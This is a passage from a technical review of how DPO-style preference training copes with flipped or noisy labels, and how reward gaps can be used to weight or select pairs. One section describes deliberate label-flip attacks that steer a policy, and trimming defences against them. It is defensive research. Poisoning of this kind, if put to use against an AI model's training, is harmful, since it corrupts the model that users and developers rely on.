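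Theory predicts roughly this pattern, since matching a clean dataset takes about 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are flipped, 6 times as many at 30% and 100 times as many at 45%.

In later experiments, too, the first flips did the least harm, though the amounts vary. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task was 83.0% with 10% of labels flipped, 81.5% with 20% and 79.6% with 30%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests flip rates up to 40% in four settings. Flipping the first 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by 5 to 8.5 points, and flipping the next 20% lowered it by another 8.5 to 11.

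### What filtering by confidence recovered

Gao and colleagues also tried to undo the damage from the corrupted labels. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made the results clearly worse. A larger $\beta$ generally didn't help and sometimes hurt, which fits the shrinkage argument that $\beta$ should be smaller.

Filtering did better. The filter applied the sigmoid function to the size of each pair's gold reward gap to get a confidence, and kept only the pairs whose confidence was above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of about 1.39 and removed more than half of the pairs. It still raised the win rate at every noise rate on both tasks when the noise was stochastic or Gaussian, but it didn't help against random noise. At a threshold of 0.99, so few pairs remained that performance suffered at every noise rate.

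Selecting pairs with large gaps brought no net benefit under random noise, where those pairs are mislabelled as often as close pairs. Their advantage under the other two kinds of noise therefore probably came from cleaner labels. The inflation that Deng and colleagues describe can't explain that advantage, because the gold gap does not contain the labeller's error.

This filter measured gaps with the same model that defined the correct labels, which no real filter could do. An ordinary reward model would misjudge some of the gaps, so the gain would probably be smaller. However, the filter used only the size of the gold gap and ignored its sign, which would have revealed every wrong label.

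### Finding flipped pairs by perplexity

To find random flips, a method needs some independent judgement of which response is better. Kong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, obtain one from a helper model. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a model finds a text, averaged over its tokens. For each pair they calculate

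$$\log \mathrm{PPL}(\text{chosen}) - \log \mathrm{PPL}(\text{rejected}).$$

A high value means that the helper assigns a lower probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one, which suggests a flipped label. Unlike the implicit reward gap, this difference doesn't use a reference model and doesn't grow with the length of the responses.

Before any preference training, the difference can't be used to identify flipped pairs, because its values for flipped and correct pairs overlap almost completely. Kong and colleagues therefore train the helper with DPO on about 50 pairs whose labels they know to be right. The values then form two overlapping humps, and they fit a normal curve to each. They take the most extreme pairs, reverse the labels of those that look flipped, and add them all to the helper's training data. Repeating this process pushes the humps further apart. Finally, they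 reverse the label of every pair that falls on the flipped-looking side of the point where the curves cross, and train the actual policy on the corrected data.

The table gives their reward accuracy, a measure of how often the trained model ranks the better response higher on held-out pairs. The model is Llama 2 7B and the dataset is Golden HH, a version of HH with about 12,000 training pairs.

| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% | 30% | 40% |
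|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.5 | 82.6 | 68.5 | 53.2 |
| Label smoothing | 96.0 | 90.9 | 83.2 | 65.6 |
| Robust DPO | 96.7 | 95.2 | 93.9 | 90.5 |
| PerpCorrect, then DPO | 97.5 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Separate reward model (for PPO) | 96.6 | 92.7 | 90.2 | 86.3 |

Ordinary DPO loses far more here than in the other experiments, even though the labels still contain enough information to rank most pairs correctly. At a flip rate of 40%, robust DPO learned to rank about 90% of pairs correctly from the same labels, and a separate reward model trained without any correction reached 86%. This supports the view that DPO is more sensitive to noise than RLHF with a reward model.

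However, Golden HH is an easy test. It replaces the chosen responses in HH with higher-quality ones, so the two responses in a pair come from different sources and a helper model can learn to tell them apart. On OpenAssistant Conversations, which Kong and colleagues call more complex, PerpCorrect reached 71% at a flip rate of 10% and 68% at 40%, while ordinary DPO fell from 67% to 52%. Robust DPO was worse than ordinary DPO at every flip rate.

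PerpCorrect's accuracy also depends on the number of clean pairs. With 40% of the labels flipped on Golden HH, it reached 81% accuracy with 10 clean pairs, less than robust DPO, and 95% with 50. The method takes considerable extra compute because it repeatedly trains a helper model as large as the policy.

### Correcting labels during training

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, do without clean pairs and a helper. They use the policy's own implicit gap $m$ as evidence about each label, which may be clean, flipped or a tie. Training starts with ordinary DPO. After that, they subtract a running average from $m$ and divide by a running standard deviation, which gives a standardised gap $z$. The three possibilities then receive shares

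$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto a_1 e^{z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{flip}} \propto a_2 e^{-z/\tau}, \qquad q_{\text{tie}} \propto a_3 e^{-|z|/\tau'},$$

which add up to one. The constants $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are starting weights, while $\tau$ and $\tau'$ control how quickly the shares change with $z$. The corrected loss mixes the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that pulls the gap towards zero, in proportion to the shares. When no share stands out, training stays close to ordinary DPO.

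With equal starting weights and the default $\tau = 0.55$ and $\tau' = 1.15$, a pair whose gap is one standard deviation below the average has a flip share of 91%. But a below-average gap can still be positive. If the average gap and the standard deviation are both 1, a pair with a gap of 0.5 has a flip share of 70%, even though the policy agrees with its label. Starting weights that favour clean labels would reduce this problem but not remove it.

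Cho and colleagues tested the detector by flipping 20% of the labels. It scored 0.731, meaning that a flipped pair had a higher flip share than an unflipped one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The average flip share was 0.47 for flipped pairs and 0.20 for unflipped pairs. Because there were four times as many unflipped pairs, they accounted for over 60% of the total flip share.

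Some of those corrections may have been right. Cho and colleagues checked 8,000 untouched UltraFeedback pairs with an independent reward model, which disagreed with 22.9% of the original labels. The flip share predicted these disagreements fairly well. The reward model also makes mistakes, so 22.9% is not a measured error rate for the labels.

Even so, it shows how randomly flipping labels in natural data can add less noise than intended. If 22.9% of labels were already wrong, flipping 20% at random would correct some of them, so the share of wrong labels would rise by only about 11 points, to about 34%. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by simulating all their labels.

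The policy did well even though the detection was imprecise. Cho and colleagues compared its answers to 80 prompts with those of a DPO model trained on unflipped labels. PLC-DPO won 67% of comparisons at a flip rate of 5% and 62% at 30%, while robust DPO's win rate fell from 49% to 27%. With so few prompts, differences of a few points mean little. The judge was also the reward model whose scores had disagreed with the labels, but PLC-DPO's answers also beat DPO's in a separate check without added flips, judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6.

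*CompassDPO* (2026), first released that March as wDPO, likewise uses the implicit gap to guide training, without a separate reward model. It focuses on safety training and on how unreliable pairs distort the combined update from a batch.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, are more cautious about discounting or reversing labels. They scale the implicit gap without subtracting the average, so a pair keeps its full weight unless the policy contradicts its label. The weight then falls as the contradiction grows, and a strong enough contradiction reverses the label. Their win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, and it matched that of the strongest recent method. The corrections were concentrated on the flipped labels.

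No detector can find every flipped label when each pair has only one label and many of the reward gaps are modest. Suppose that half the labels are flipped and a detector is given the exact true reward gap $d$. Its best guess about whether a label was flipped is still wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% at a gap of 1 and 5% at a gap of 3. If only 20% are flipped, the detector should reverse a label that contradicts the true gap only when the gap exceeds $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Below that, it is more likely that the rater preferred the worse response than that the label was flipped.

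### Results without added flips

Robust methods sometimes beat DPO even without added label noise. *ROPO* (2024), which combines a modified loss with repeated filtering, outperformed DPO by 16.0% on TL;DR in this setting. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) introduced Dr.DPO, which gives less weight to pairs with a high loss. With no labels flipped, its preference accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 63.6% for DPO. With 40% flipped, it was 58.8%, compared with 55.2%. Both papers take the gain without flips as a sign of errors in the original labels.

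That is possible, but a loss that is better for some other reason would produce the same result. If Dr.DPO does better because it handles label errors well, its lead over DPO should grow with the number of errors, but the lead was only about a point larger at 40% label errors than at zero.

The gains also vary with the dataset. In Cho and colleagues' tests, ROPO won about 60% of comparisons against DPO after training on the original UltraFeedback pairs, but only 35% after training on Nectar, another set of AI-ranked responses. PLC-DPO roughly tied with DPO on Nectar without added flips and won 72% of comparisons when 30% of labels were flipped. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025), DPO-PRO did slightly worse than the baseline at low noise and better at high noise. A robust loss can be a poor choice for a carefully labelled dataset.

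### When the flips are not random

Gao and colleagues concluded that the rate of noise matters, but not its type. However, none of their simulated labellers had a consistent bias, such as favouring long answers. Natural errors may well be biased in this way, and an experiment that flips labels at random can't show whether they are.

Xu and colleagues made label flipping somewhat more realistic by having its probability depend on the pair. DPO's quality fell quickly as flips increased, while their own loss performed consistently. Its estimated flip probabilities also separated flipped from unflipped pairs. But Xu and colleagues designed the pattern of errors themselves, so the test doesn't show that real raters err this way.

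Detection can fail completely when the flipped pairs are difficult ones. When Cho and colleagues flipped such pairs, their detector scored 0.493 at a flip rate of 20%, no better than guessing. At 5% it scored 0.293, which means that flipped pairs usually looked more trustworthy than the others. This may be because the policy already ranked many of these pairs wrongly, so a flipped label agreed with it.

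In the extreme case, an attacker flips labels deliberately. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose scoring each pair by $\beta$ times the size of the feature difference between its responses, which equals the size of the change that a flip would make to the pair's gradient. The defender then removes the $K$ highest-scoring pairs, where $K$ is the largest number of flips to guard against. This defence doesn't try to identify the flipped pairs, and a pair's score is the same whichever way its label points.

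The experiment used 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, a Reddit dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. The policy was a log-linear model on fixed text features, far smaller than a language model. The table gives each trained policy's KL divergence from one trained on the clean data. This measures how much the policy changed, which may differ from how much its quality fell.

| Which labels are flipped | Ordinary DPO | Robust DPO | Trimming |
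|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| Highest scores | 0.155 | 0.304 | 0.018 |
| Chosen to steer the policy | 0.289 | 1.079 | 0.335 |

Flipping labels chosen to steer the policy moved ordinary DPO seven times as far as flipping the same number at random. Robust DPO, given the correct flip rate, removed three quarters of the damage from random flips but made the other two cases much worse. Its correction assumes that flips are random, and in those two cases it amplified the wrong labels.

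Trimming worked very well when the flips fell on exactly the pairs it removes. The remaining 0.018 comes from the lost data, since removing the same pairs from a clean dataset moved the policy equally far. A softer version, which reduces the weight of high-scoring pairs instead of discarding them, moved the policy by only 0.007 on clean data but left 0.064 of the damage from flips on those pairs. The lost data may be especially valuable, because a large feature difference also makes a pair informative in the linear theory.

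Trimming was worse than no defence against the flips chosen to steer the policy. It caught only 42% of them and discarded many good pairs. Combining trimming with a penalty for moving away from the reference model reduced the distance to 0.118, but the penalty alone reduced it to 0.130. On clean data, the penalty alone moved the policy by 0.069, more than randomly flipping 30% of the labels did without the penalty.

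## Training experiments that weight pairs by reward gap

Researchers can often estimate how much better one response is than the other, using a reward model or raters' scores, even when they don't know which labels are wrong. Several methods keep the labels and use this estimate to change how strongly each pair affects the policy.

### Three places to put the gap

Let $R$ be a pair's external reward gap and $m$ the policy's implicit reward gap. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) points out that ordinary DPO ignores $R$, so at the first update, when $m=0$, every pair has the same weight regardless of its quality scores.

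One way to include $R$ in the loss is to multiply by a weight $w$ that grows with $R$, which gives $-w\log\sigma(m)$. Another is to use a soft target, which applies the earlier label-smoothing formula but gives each pair its own probability $q=\sigma(R)$. A third is to subtract an offset $\delta$ inside the sigmoid, which gives $-\log\sigma(m-\delta)$, so the policy has to reach a larger gap to get the same loss.

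The table compares the pull towards the chosen response for a close pair ($R=0.25$) and a clear pair ($R=4$), using $w=\sqrt{R}$ and $\delta=R$.

| Use of the gap | Pull | Close, $m=0$ | Clear, $m=0$ | Close, $m=2$ | Clear, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | $\sigma(-m)$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Multiplier | $w\,\sigma(-m)$ | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Soft target | $q-\sigma(m)$ | 0.06 | 0.48 | −0.32 | 0.10 |
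| Offset | $\sigma(\delta-m)$ | 0.56 | 0.98 | 0.15 | 0.88 |

With the multiplier, the clear pair's gradient is always four times as large as the close pair's. With the offset, the two gradients are nearly equal at first, but the clear pair's is six times as large at a policy gap of 2, and the ratio approaches 43 as the policy gaps grow. With the soft target, a pair's gradient falls to zero when $m=R$ and reverses direction when $m$ exceeds $R$.

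Only the soft target gives the policy's gap a finite value to settle at. *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the gap keeps growing under DPO, though no faster than the logarithm of training time. Under IPO, a loss that penalises the squared distance from a fixed target, the gap settles at a finite value. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a method closely related to the soft target, which trains the implicit gap to match the gap given by a reward model.

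All these methods require someone to choose numbers. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) discuss the same three forms for reward models trained on graded human judgements, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". They object that researchers set the values by hand. For example, one scheme gives four grades the probabilities 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to Bradley-Terry gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. Their alternative learns the boundaries between grades together with the reward model.

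### Reward Difference Optimization

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested a method they call Reward Difference Optimization, which multiplies each pair's loss by $R^\alpha$, where $R$ is the pair's reward gap and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$, every pair counts equally. At $\alpha=0.5$, gaps of 4 and 0.25 get weights of 2 and 0.5, so a sixteenfold difference in the gap becomes a fourfold difference in weight.

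The multiplier works with almost any preference loss. Wang and colleagues applied it to DPO, RRHF and KTO. RRHF combines a ranking loss with imitation of preferred responses, and KTO learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable.

A reward model scores each response without seeing the other. Wang and colleagues reasoned that people find direct comparison easier, so they also built a difference model, which reads the prompt and both responses as one text. An extra output layer turns the network's representation of the last token into a single number, $f(x,y_1,y_2)$. A positive number means the first response is better, and its size indicates by how much.

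Reading the responses together makes their order matter. Subtracting two separate scores always gives zero for identical responses, and the result changes sign when the responses swap places. A difference model has to learn both facts, so Wang and colleagues added two regularizing losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dup}} = f(x,y_1,y_1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rev}} = \big[f(x,y_1,y_2)+f(x,y_2,y_1)\big]^2.$$

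If a model favours whichever response comes first, and outputs 1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other, the reverse loss is 1. This loss is zero only when the two numbers sum to zero. The duplication loss penalises the same bias by comparing a response with itself.

On held-out HH pairs, the difference model agreed with 71.5% of the human labels, compared with 67.5% for a reward model that also trained for one epoch (one pass through the data). Training the reward model for three epochs raised its agreement to 69.8%, which closed over half of the gap. Without the regularizing losses, the difference model's agreement fell to 70.8%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance with about 5,100 test pairs.

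The model's predictions matched 62.6% of labels when the predicted difference was below 1, and 97.7% when it was 3 or more. Large weights therefore go mostly to pairs whose labels are probably right, which makes the multiplier a milder version of Gao and colleagues' confidence filter. The model was somewhat overconfident at intermediate differences. For differences of 1 to 2, for example, it matched 71.7% of labels, while the Bradley-Terry model predicts 73% to 88%.

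### Negative gaps and the size of the weights

$R$ is negative whenever the scoring model disagrees with a label. At 71.5% accuracy, this happens for more than a quarter of held-out pairs, though probably for fewer of the pairs the model trained on. Wang and colleagues give no rule for these cases. At $\alpha=0.5$ the weight would be the square root of a negative number. At $\alpha=1$ it would be negative, which would reverse the gradient. Correcting a label also reverses the gradient, but that gradient shrinks as the policy learns the new label. With a negative weight, the gradient grows as the policy moves, and the loss has no lower bound.

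Since both values of $\alpha$ gave good and very similar results, the training code presumably handled negative gaps somehow. It might have set the weights of those pairs to zero, which discards them, or ignored the minus sign, which would give large weights to the pairs whose labels disagree most with the scoring model. These would be quite different methods. The problem need not arise in the HH+ dataset used for RRHF, because a reward model ranked its responses.

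Soft targets and offsets need no special rule for negative gaps. With a gap of −4, the soft target's initial pull is −0.48, nearly the same as flipping the label. An offset of −4 gives an initial pull of 0.02, so the pair has almost no influence unless the policy's gap also becomes strongly negative.

Wang and colleagues also do not describe rescaling the weights to average 1. If the average weight is 1.5, the gradients are about 50% larger overall, much like raising the learning rate. A gain over ordinary DPO at the same nominal learning rate could then come from larger steps rather than from favouring the right pairs. Optimizers such as Adam reduce this problem because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, which mostly cancels a constant factor.

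Adam does not cancel the effect of a uniform multiplier in RRHF, because the multiplier applies to the ranking loss but not to the imitation loss. Giving every pair a weight of 1.5 would still make ranking count for more relative to imitation. A simple control would give every pair the average weight.

Wang and colleagues argue that the weights change only how fast the policy learns each pair, not the optimal policy. This is true if the policy can fit every pair separately and all the weights are positive. In a real model, pairs share parameters, and when the model can't fit them all, the weights influence which ones it fits. Learning speed may also matter more than the optimum, since their DPO runs lasted just one epoch.

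### Results with 7B models

The policies were 7-billion-parameter models, mostly Alpaca-7B. For each of 300 test prompts, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and moonshot-v1 compared answers from models trained with and without weighting, and a majority vote decided which answer was better.

| Dataset and method | Weighted won | Tied | Weighted lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH, RRHF | 79.0% | 4.7% | 16.3% |
| HH, DPO | 41.7% | 21.0% | 37.3% |
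| HH, KTO | 47.0% | 24.0% | 29.0% |
| TL;DR, RRHF | 47.7% | 14.3% | 38.0% |
| TL;DR, DPO | 49.7% | 8.0% | 42.3% |

For DPO on HH, this is about 125 wins to 112. If the two policies were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about four times in ten. On TL;DR, the DPO result was 149 to 127, and a difference at least that large would occur about one time in five. Both differences are in the expected direction but could easily be luck.

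The gain for RRHF on HH is far too large to be chance. The weights' average size may explain part of it, because only in RRHF does that size change the balance between two losses. RRHF also had more to gain from weighting. HH+ has six responses per prompt, four of them from the same model, so many of its pairs are probably close in reward.

With KTO, the weighted policy's lead came almost entirely from one judge. The policy won by 46.0% to 10.7% under GPT-3.5, but by only 38.0% to 35.3% under GPT-4 and 27.7% to 26.3% under moonshot-v1.

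Wang and colleagues also asked three graduate students to judge answers, but both policies in that test were trained with weights, so no human compared weighted with unweighted training. The policy trained with weights from the difference model beat the one trained with weights from the reward model by 45% to 39%, a gap that could again be due to chance with 300 prompts.

### Offsets

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, put the gap inside the sigmoid. They call the method ODPO and set the offset to $\alpha\log R$, usually with $\alpha=1$, where $R$ is the difference between the two responses' scores. This choice makes the offset very similar to a multiplier. The pull is

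$$\sigma(\alpha\log R - m) = \frac{R^\alpha}{R^\alpha+e^{m}},$$

whereas the multiplier $R^\alpha$ gives $R^\alpha/(1+e^{m})$. At $\alpha=0.5$ and a policy gap of 2, the clear pair from the first table gets a pull of 0.21 from the offset and 0.24 from the multiplier, and the close pair gets 0.06 from both. The methods differ most on pairs that the policy ranks wrongly, where the offset's pull never exceeds 1 but the multiplier's can approach $R^\alpha$.

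The logarithm of the score difference is negative when the difference is below 1. In ODPO's test on film reviews, scores ran from 0 to 2, so two positive reviews might score 1.9 and 1.6. The offset would then be −1.2, which lowers the pair's initial pull from 0.50 to 0.23. ODPO therefore reduces the pull of close pairs as well as increasing the pull of clear ones.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive reviews, using many values of $\beta$. Of the runs with the best trade-offs between sentiment and distance from the starting model, 66% to 100% used ODPO, depending on the size of the dataset. In a separate test, ODPO cut toxicity almost by half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it. DPO came closer to ODPO with 10,000 pairs. Using the raw score difference as the offset instead of its logarithm moved the policy much further from the starting model for the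 same reward, with a KL divergence of about 1 instead of 0.4.

The evidence on summaries is weaker. Amini and colleagues compared the two methods directly on 100 TL;DR posts at five sampling temperatures, and ODPO's win rates were 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57%. Only the 62% is clearly different from chance.

### Multiplier against offset

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) ran a better-controlled test of the multiplier on reward models in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and the researchers excluded pairs on which the judges disagreed strongly or had no overall preference. The averaged judgement determined both the label and its strength (1, 2 or 3), so gaps could not be negative. The researchers also tuned hyperparameters and reported a learning rate for each loss, which makes it less likely that differences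 between the losses came from the learning rate. The comparison did not involve a policy, so it does not show whether a better reward model would lead to a better policy.

On RewardBench, the ordinary loss and the offset both scored 91.5, and the multiplier scored 92.7. When the models started from one already trained to predict helpfulness, the ordinary loss scored 92.7, the offset 93.0 and the multiplier 93.7. The multiplier led by only about a point both times. In the first comparison, it scored about 3 points higher than the ordinary loss on hard chat questions and about 2 points lower on reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) adopted the multiplier for its reward models because of this result.

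The ranking reversed when the methods were used to train policies. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with DPO, using the score difference between the two responses as either a multiplier or an offset. They repeated the main experiments with six random seeds and used the reward model UltraRM to compare each policy's answers with those from ordinary DPO. The offset won 61.3% of comparisons and the multiplier 53.7%. UltraRM had itself been trained on UltraFeedback, but an independent reward model ranked the methods in the same order.

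The two policies ranked held-out pairs about equally well, with 71.9% accuracy for the offset and 72.1% for the multiplier. The offset's advantage appeared only in the text the policies generated. One possible reason is that positive offsets strengthen the training signal from every pair and so move the policy further from its reference model. A constant offset of 1, which contains no information about any pair's gap, won 54.9% of comparisons, slightly more than the multiplier. Comparing the score-based offset with a constant offset of the same average size would show how much the individual gaps contribute.

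### Margins from comparing preferences

Chittepu and colleagues' own method, DPO-PoP, doesn't need numerical scores. An annotator looks at two preference pairs and says which preference is stronger. If $m_s$ is the policy's gap on the stronger pair and $m_w$ its gap on the weaker one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(m_s-\operatorname{clip}(m_w)\big).$$

The offset is the weaker pair's gap, so training pushes the stronger pair's gap above it. The policy gets no gradient from the weaker pair in this comparison, because it could otherwise lower the loss by learning to reverse the weaker preference. Clipping keeps the offset between zero and a fixed maximum. A slowly updated copy of the policy computes the offset, which keeps it from changing suddenly.

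The choice of comparisons also affects the weights. If pairs are compared at random and only the stronger one is trained, a pair stronger than 90% of the others is trained in about 90% of its comparisons, and one stronger than 10% in about 10%. DPO-PoP with random comparisons therefore combines an offset with a multiplier based on rank.

This version won 62.4% of comparisons against ordinary DPO, about the same share as the score-based offset. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 14.2%, compared with 12.4% for the offset and 11.7% for ordinary DPO.

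A second version gives every pair equal representation by comparing each with two weaker ones. It ranked 80.0% of held-out pairs correctly, about 9 percentage points more than ordinary DPO, but won only 57.8% of comparisons on generated answers. The gain in ranking doesn't seem to come from information about which preferences are stronger, since accuracy rose slightly when Chittepu and colleagues replaced the comparison labels with random ones.

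Those comparisons came from UltraFeedback's scores, which the method is meant to work without. In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 compared preferences drawn from a set of 5,000 pairs and agreed with the order implied by the scores 75.4% of the time. DPO-PoP won 62.2% of UltraRM's comparisons against ordinary DPO, and the score-based offset won 56.9%. On AlpacaEval 2 the difference was small (11.1% to 10.4%), and the confidence intervals overlapped.

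### Soft labels without a stopping point

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) starts from a probability $p$ that the chosen response is better. Conservative DPO uses $p$ as a soft target. The paper's alternative, GDPO, multiplies the implicit reward gap $m$ by $2p-1$, so the loss is $-\log\sigma((2p-1)m)$. The factor is 0 for an evenly matched pair and 1 for a certain preference.

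At the start of training, the soft target and GDPO exert the same pull, because $(2p-1)/2 = p-0.5$. At a policy gap of 2, the soft target pulls the close pair back with a strength of 0.32, while GDPO still pulls it forward with a strength of 0.05. GDPO's pull never reverses, so GDPO behaves more like a multiplier than a soft target.

The experiments used PaLM 2 models, and a larger one supplied the probabilities. Most probabilities in the original public datasets were above 0.95, where GDPO barely differs from DPO, so the researchers created new pairs with more moderate preferences. On a planning task, GDPO's answers beat GPT-4's 72.4% of the time, compared with 66.2% for DPO and 35.7% for conservative DPO. On TL;DR and HH, GDPO led DPO by only about 1 to 4 points. The model that supplied the training labels also judged the answers, which may have favoured methods that follow its preferences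 closely.

Conservative DPO was nevertheless the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the labelling model preferred. The researchers explain this with a small simulation in which the most common response in the data has a low reward. A method that learns the rewards accurately leaves that response the most probable, while methods that exaggerate the rewards shift the policy to a better response. Lowering $\beta$ would also let accurate rewards move the policy further, so conservative DPO's poor answers may partly reflect the choice of $\beta$.

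GDPO worked best at $\beta=0.3$ and DPO at 0.1, so comparing them at the same $\beta$ would have hidden much of GDPO's benefit. At these settings, the initial gradient with respect to the log-probabilities is 2.7 times as large as in DPO for a pair with $p=0.95$, and 0.3 times as large for a pair with $p=0.55$.

### Thresholds that depend on the dataset

SimPO, a 2024 variant of DPO, has no reference model. Its loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(a_w-a_l)-\gamma)$, where $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, and $\gamma$ is a constant offset. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) notes that ODPO and SimPO share a general formula but define the reward differently.

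Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *ξ-DPO* that the right offset depends on the gaps in the dataset. With Pythia-2.8B, reducing $\gamma$ from 6 to 1 raised the win rate from 3.2% to 49.5% on data with small gaps, but slightly lowered it, from 31.5% to 30.2%, on data with large gaps. However, they used $\beta=2$ for the small-gap data and $\beta=10$ for the large-gap data. Measured in log-probabilities, the offset is $\gamma/\beta$, which fell from 3 to 0.5 on the small-gap data and from 0.6 to 0.1 on the large-gap data. The small-gap data may have looked more sensitive partly because the offsets tested on them were five times as large.

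Their method removes $\beta$ by dividing the difference by the size of the sum:

$$\rho = \frac{a_w-a_l}{|a_w+a_l|}.$$

This ratio always lies between −1 and 1. If the average log-probabilities are −0.5 and −1.0, it is 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. The loss is the squared distance below a threshold $\xi$, and pairs above the threshold have almost no effect. The ratio measures how much more probable the chosen response is under the policy, not how much better it is, so the method gives least weight to pairs that the policy already separates well.

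Fan and colleagues calculate the ratios before training and set $\xi$ to the 95th percentile for datasets with small gaps and the 99.9th for those with large gaps. The resulting thresholds ranged from 0.28 to 0.9 across four datasets. The example pair above has a ratio of 0.33, which is above the lowest threshold but far below the highest.

| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | DPO | SimPO | AlphaDPO | ξ-DPO |
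|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (large gaps) | 20.3 | 30.2 | 32.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B (large gaps) | 40.2 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B (small gaps) | 51.9 | 55.6 | 58.7 | 57.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B (small gaps) | 70.4 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 75.4 |

AlphaDPO, which gives each pair its own offset, was ahead on one of the two small-gap datasets. When the loss pulled pairs above the threshold back down to $\xi$ instead of ignoring them, the win rate on that dataset fell from 57.5% to 21.7%.

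Changing the percentile within the range tested had little effect on win rate. On one small-gap dataset, the win rate rose from 56.4% at the 90th percentile to 57.5% at the 95th. On one large-gap dataset, it rose from 32.4% at the 97th to 33.2% at the 99.9th. The highest percentile tested on each dataset gave the best win rate, so these tests don't show that small-gap data need a lower percentile. A direct test would use the 99.9th percentile on both datasets.

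### Weighting by probability instead of quality

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to write its two responses, to make a fixed dataset resemble on-policy pairs. The weight is the product of one factor for each response, and it changes as the policy changes. It doesn't depend on which response is labelled as preferred, so a mislabelled pair gets the same weight as it would with the correct label.

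The probability of a whole response is tiny, so Zhou and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities. They also correct for the policy's uncertainty by dividing each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. If ten next tokens are equally likely under the policy, each has a probability of only 0.1, even though any of them is typical of the policy's output. The average is also 0.1, so each token gets a factor of 1.

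*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a proper correction must divide the response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the model that wrote it. Without this division, responses that are common under both models count twice, since they appear often in the data and also get large weights. The paper considers the WPO weight a reasonable heuristic but not an exact correction.

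With UltraFeedback pairs, WPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B, averaged over five seeds. The Mistral model reached only 22.0% without the correction for uncertainty.

Most of the improvement came from weighting by the rejected response's probability, which alone worked about as well as weighting by both responses' probabilities. Weighting by the chosen response's probability alone was worse than ordinary DPO in most settings. Pairs seem to help most when the policy might write the rejected response itself, and a reward gap does not measure how likely that is.

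## Selecting pairs by reward gap and response quality

Reward gaps can also be used to filter a dataset by keeping only the pairs with large gaps. Training on those pairs takes less compute than weighting the whole dataset, and it may also work better if their labels are cleaner. However, external and implicit gaps often select different pairs. Deng and colleagues, who argued that noisy labels shrink the learned rewards, combine the two gaps in a method called BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection).

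### How BeeS scores a pair

BeeS begins with a small helper model. Deng and colleagues train Llama-3.2-3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs drawn at random from the dataset. The helper can be smaller than the target model because models of different sizes give similar implicit reward gaps.

They then compute two reward gaps for every pair in the dataset. The implicit gap comes from comparing the helper model with its state before DPO. The external gap comes from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, the best of its size on RewardBench at the time.

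The gaps are on different scales, so the next step converts each gap $m$ to a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(m, L, U) - L}{U - L}.$$

Clipping replaces a gap below $L$ with $L$ and a gap above $U$ with $U$. The lower limit is −2 for both kinds of gap, and the upper limit sits near the top of the range, where few pairs remain. Finally, BeeS combines the two numbers:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}.$$

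If the two numbers are 0.8 and 0.7, the combined score is $0.56/(0.56+0.06) = 0.90$, higher than either alone. If they are 0.8 and 0.2, they cancel out and the score is 0.5. The pairs with the highest scores form the training set.

This is Bayes' rule if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are true probabilities, the two gaps err independently, and a label is as likely to be wrong as right before the gaps are considered. The first condition fails, so the combined number is better read as a ranking score than as a probability. With an upper limit of 10, for instance, a gap of zero indicates no preference but becomes 0.17 rather than 0.5, and a gap of 4 becomes 0.5. Deng and colleagues chose this simple conversion because they had no reliable labels for estimating the real probabilities.

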